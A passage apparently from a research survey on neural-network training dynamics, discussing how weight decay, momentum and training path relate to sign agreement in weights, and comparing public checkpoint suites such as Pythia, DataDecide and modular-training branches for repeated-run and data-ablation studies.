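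As controls, Wang, Tang and Qi compared the real groups of weights with random regroupings and ran series that changed only weight decay or only momentum. They also repeated five vision settings with two more seeds, but in two of these the repeats used twice the original learning rate. In a vision transformer trained with plain gradient descent, sign agreement at matched training loss rose with weight decay, approaching 0.9 at the strongest setting. Momentum slightly lowered sign agreement. This is good evidence that weight decay affects the updates in that model, but the detailed results for these series do not cover AdamW, which applies weight decay differently.

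Across eight training conditions with different data, learning rates and schedules, sign agreement was higher when the weights took a straighter path (rank correlation 0.98). However, both quantities describe the same weight movements, so some of this correlation follows from how they are defined.

Another relation seen in smaller models did not hold in a larger one. In the models with 70 and 160 million weights, sign agreement in the matrices rose late in training, near the point where the training loss stopped falling. In the model with 410 million weights, sign agreement began to rise at about step 85,000, while the loss was still falling. The rise can therefore happen without the loss reaching its minimum, although the two smaller models alone could have suggested that the change in loss caused it. There was only one run of each size, so these comparisons do not show how the timing varies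 between seeds.

### Public checkpoints that reduce the cost

Repeated pretraining is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) puts the cost of training with 25 seeds at about 10 million US dollars, which is why the original suite has one run per model. Researchers can now run some tests on public checkpoints without new training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, uses the additional Pythia seeds to check findings about attention heads.

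Researchers can test attributions to training data using the 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). Some of the training corpora mix two sources, DCLM and Dolma, with DCLM making up 25%, 50% or 75%. By comparing models trained on these mixtures and on each source alone, researchers can check whether an internal statistic changes gradually with the share of DCLM.

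In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) trained a starting model at each of two sizes, then continued training copies of it on separate parts of a corpus, creating branches that shared a checkpoint but differed in their data. Averaging the weights of several branches predicted well how a model trained on all of those branches' data would rank on perplexity, a measure based on loss. The researchers did not measure activations, but they released the models, so others could do so.

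| Suite | Contents | Drivers that vary |
|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 seeds at each of 5 sizes, 154 checkpoints per run | Starting weights and batches together; model size |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 corpora, 14 sizes and 3 seeds | Data; model size; starting weights and data order together |
| Na and colleagues | Continued training at 2 sizes, 130 million and 1.1 billion weights | Data after the shared checkpoint; model size |

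In the two larger suites, training settings change with model size, so a difference between models may not be due to size alone. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size according to model size. In Pythia, the three smallest models (14, 31 and 70 million weights) have the same peak learning rate, but it differs in larger ones. Comparing only those three avoids differences in peak learning rate.

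The number of complete runs is another limit. *DataDecide* trains all three seeds to completion only for its largest models, which have about a billion weights. For smaller models, it stops the second and third seeds after a quarter of the planned compute. Three runs per corpus also give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds, but a researcher could pool the estimates from all 25 corpora if their spreads are similar.

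None of these three suites varies the learning-rate schedule independently of the other drivers. They can supply repeated runs and changes of data, but the cooldown branches in the proposed planted-cause test would need new training. Those branches could start from the ten Pythia seeds if the optimizer's running averages are available.
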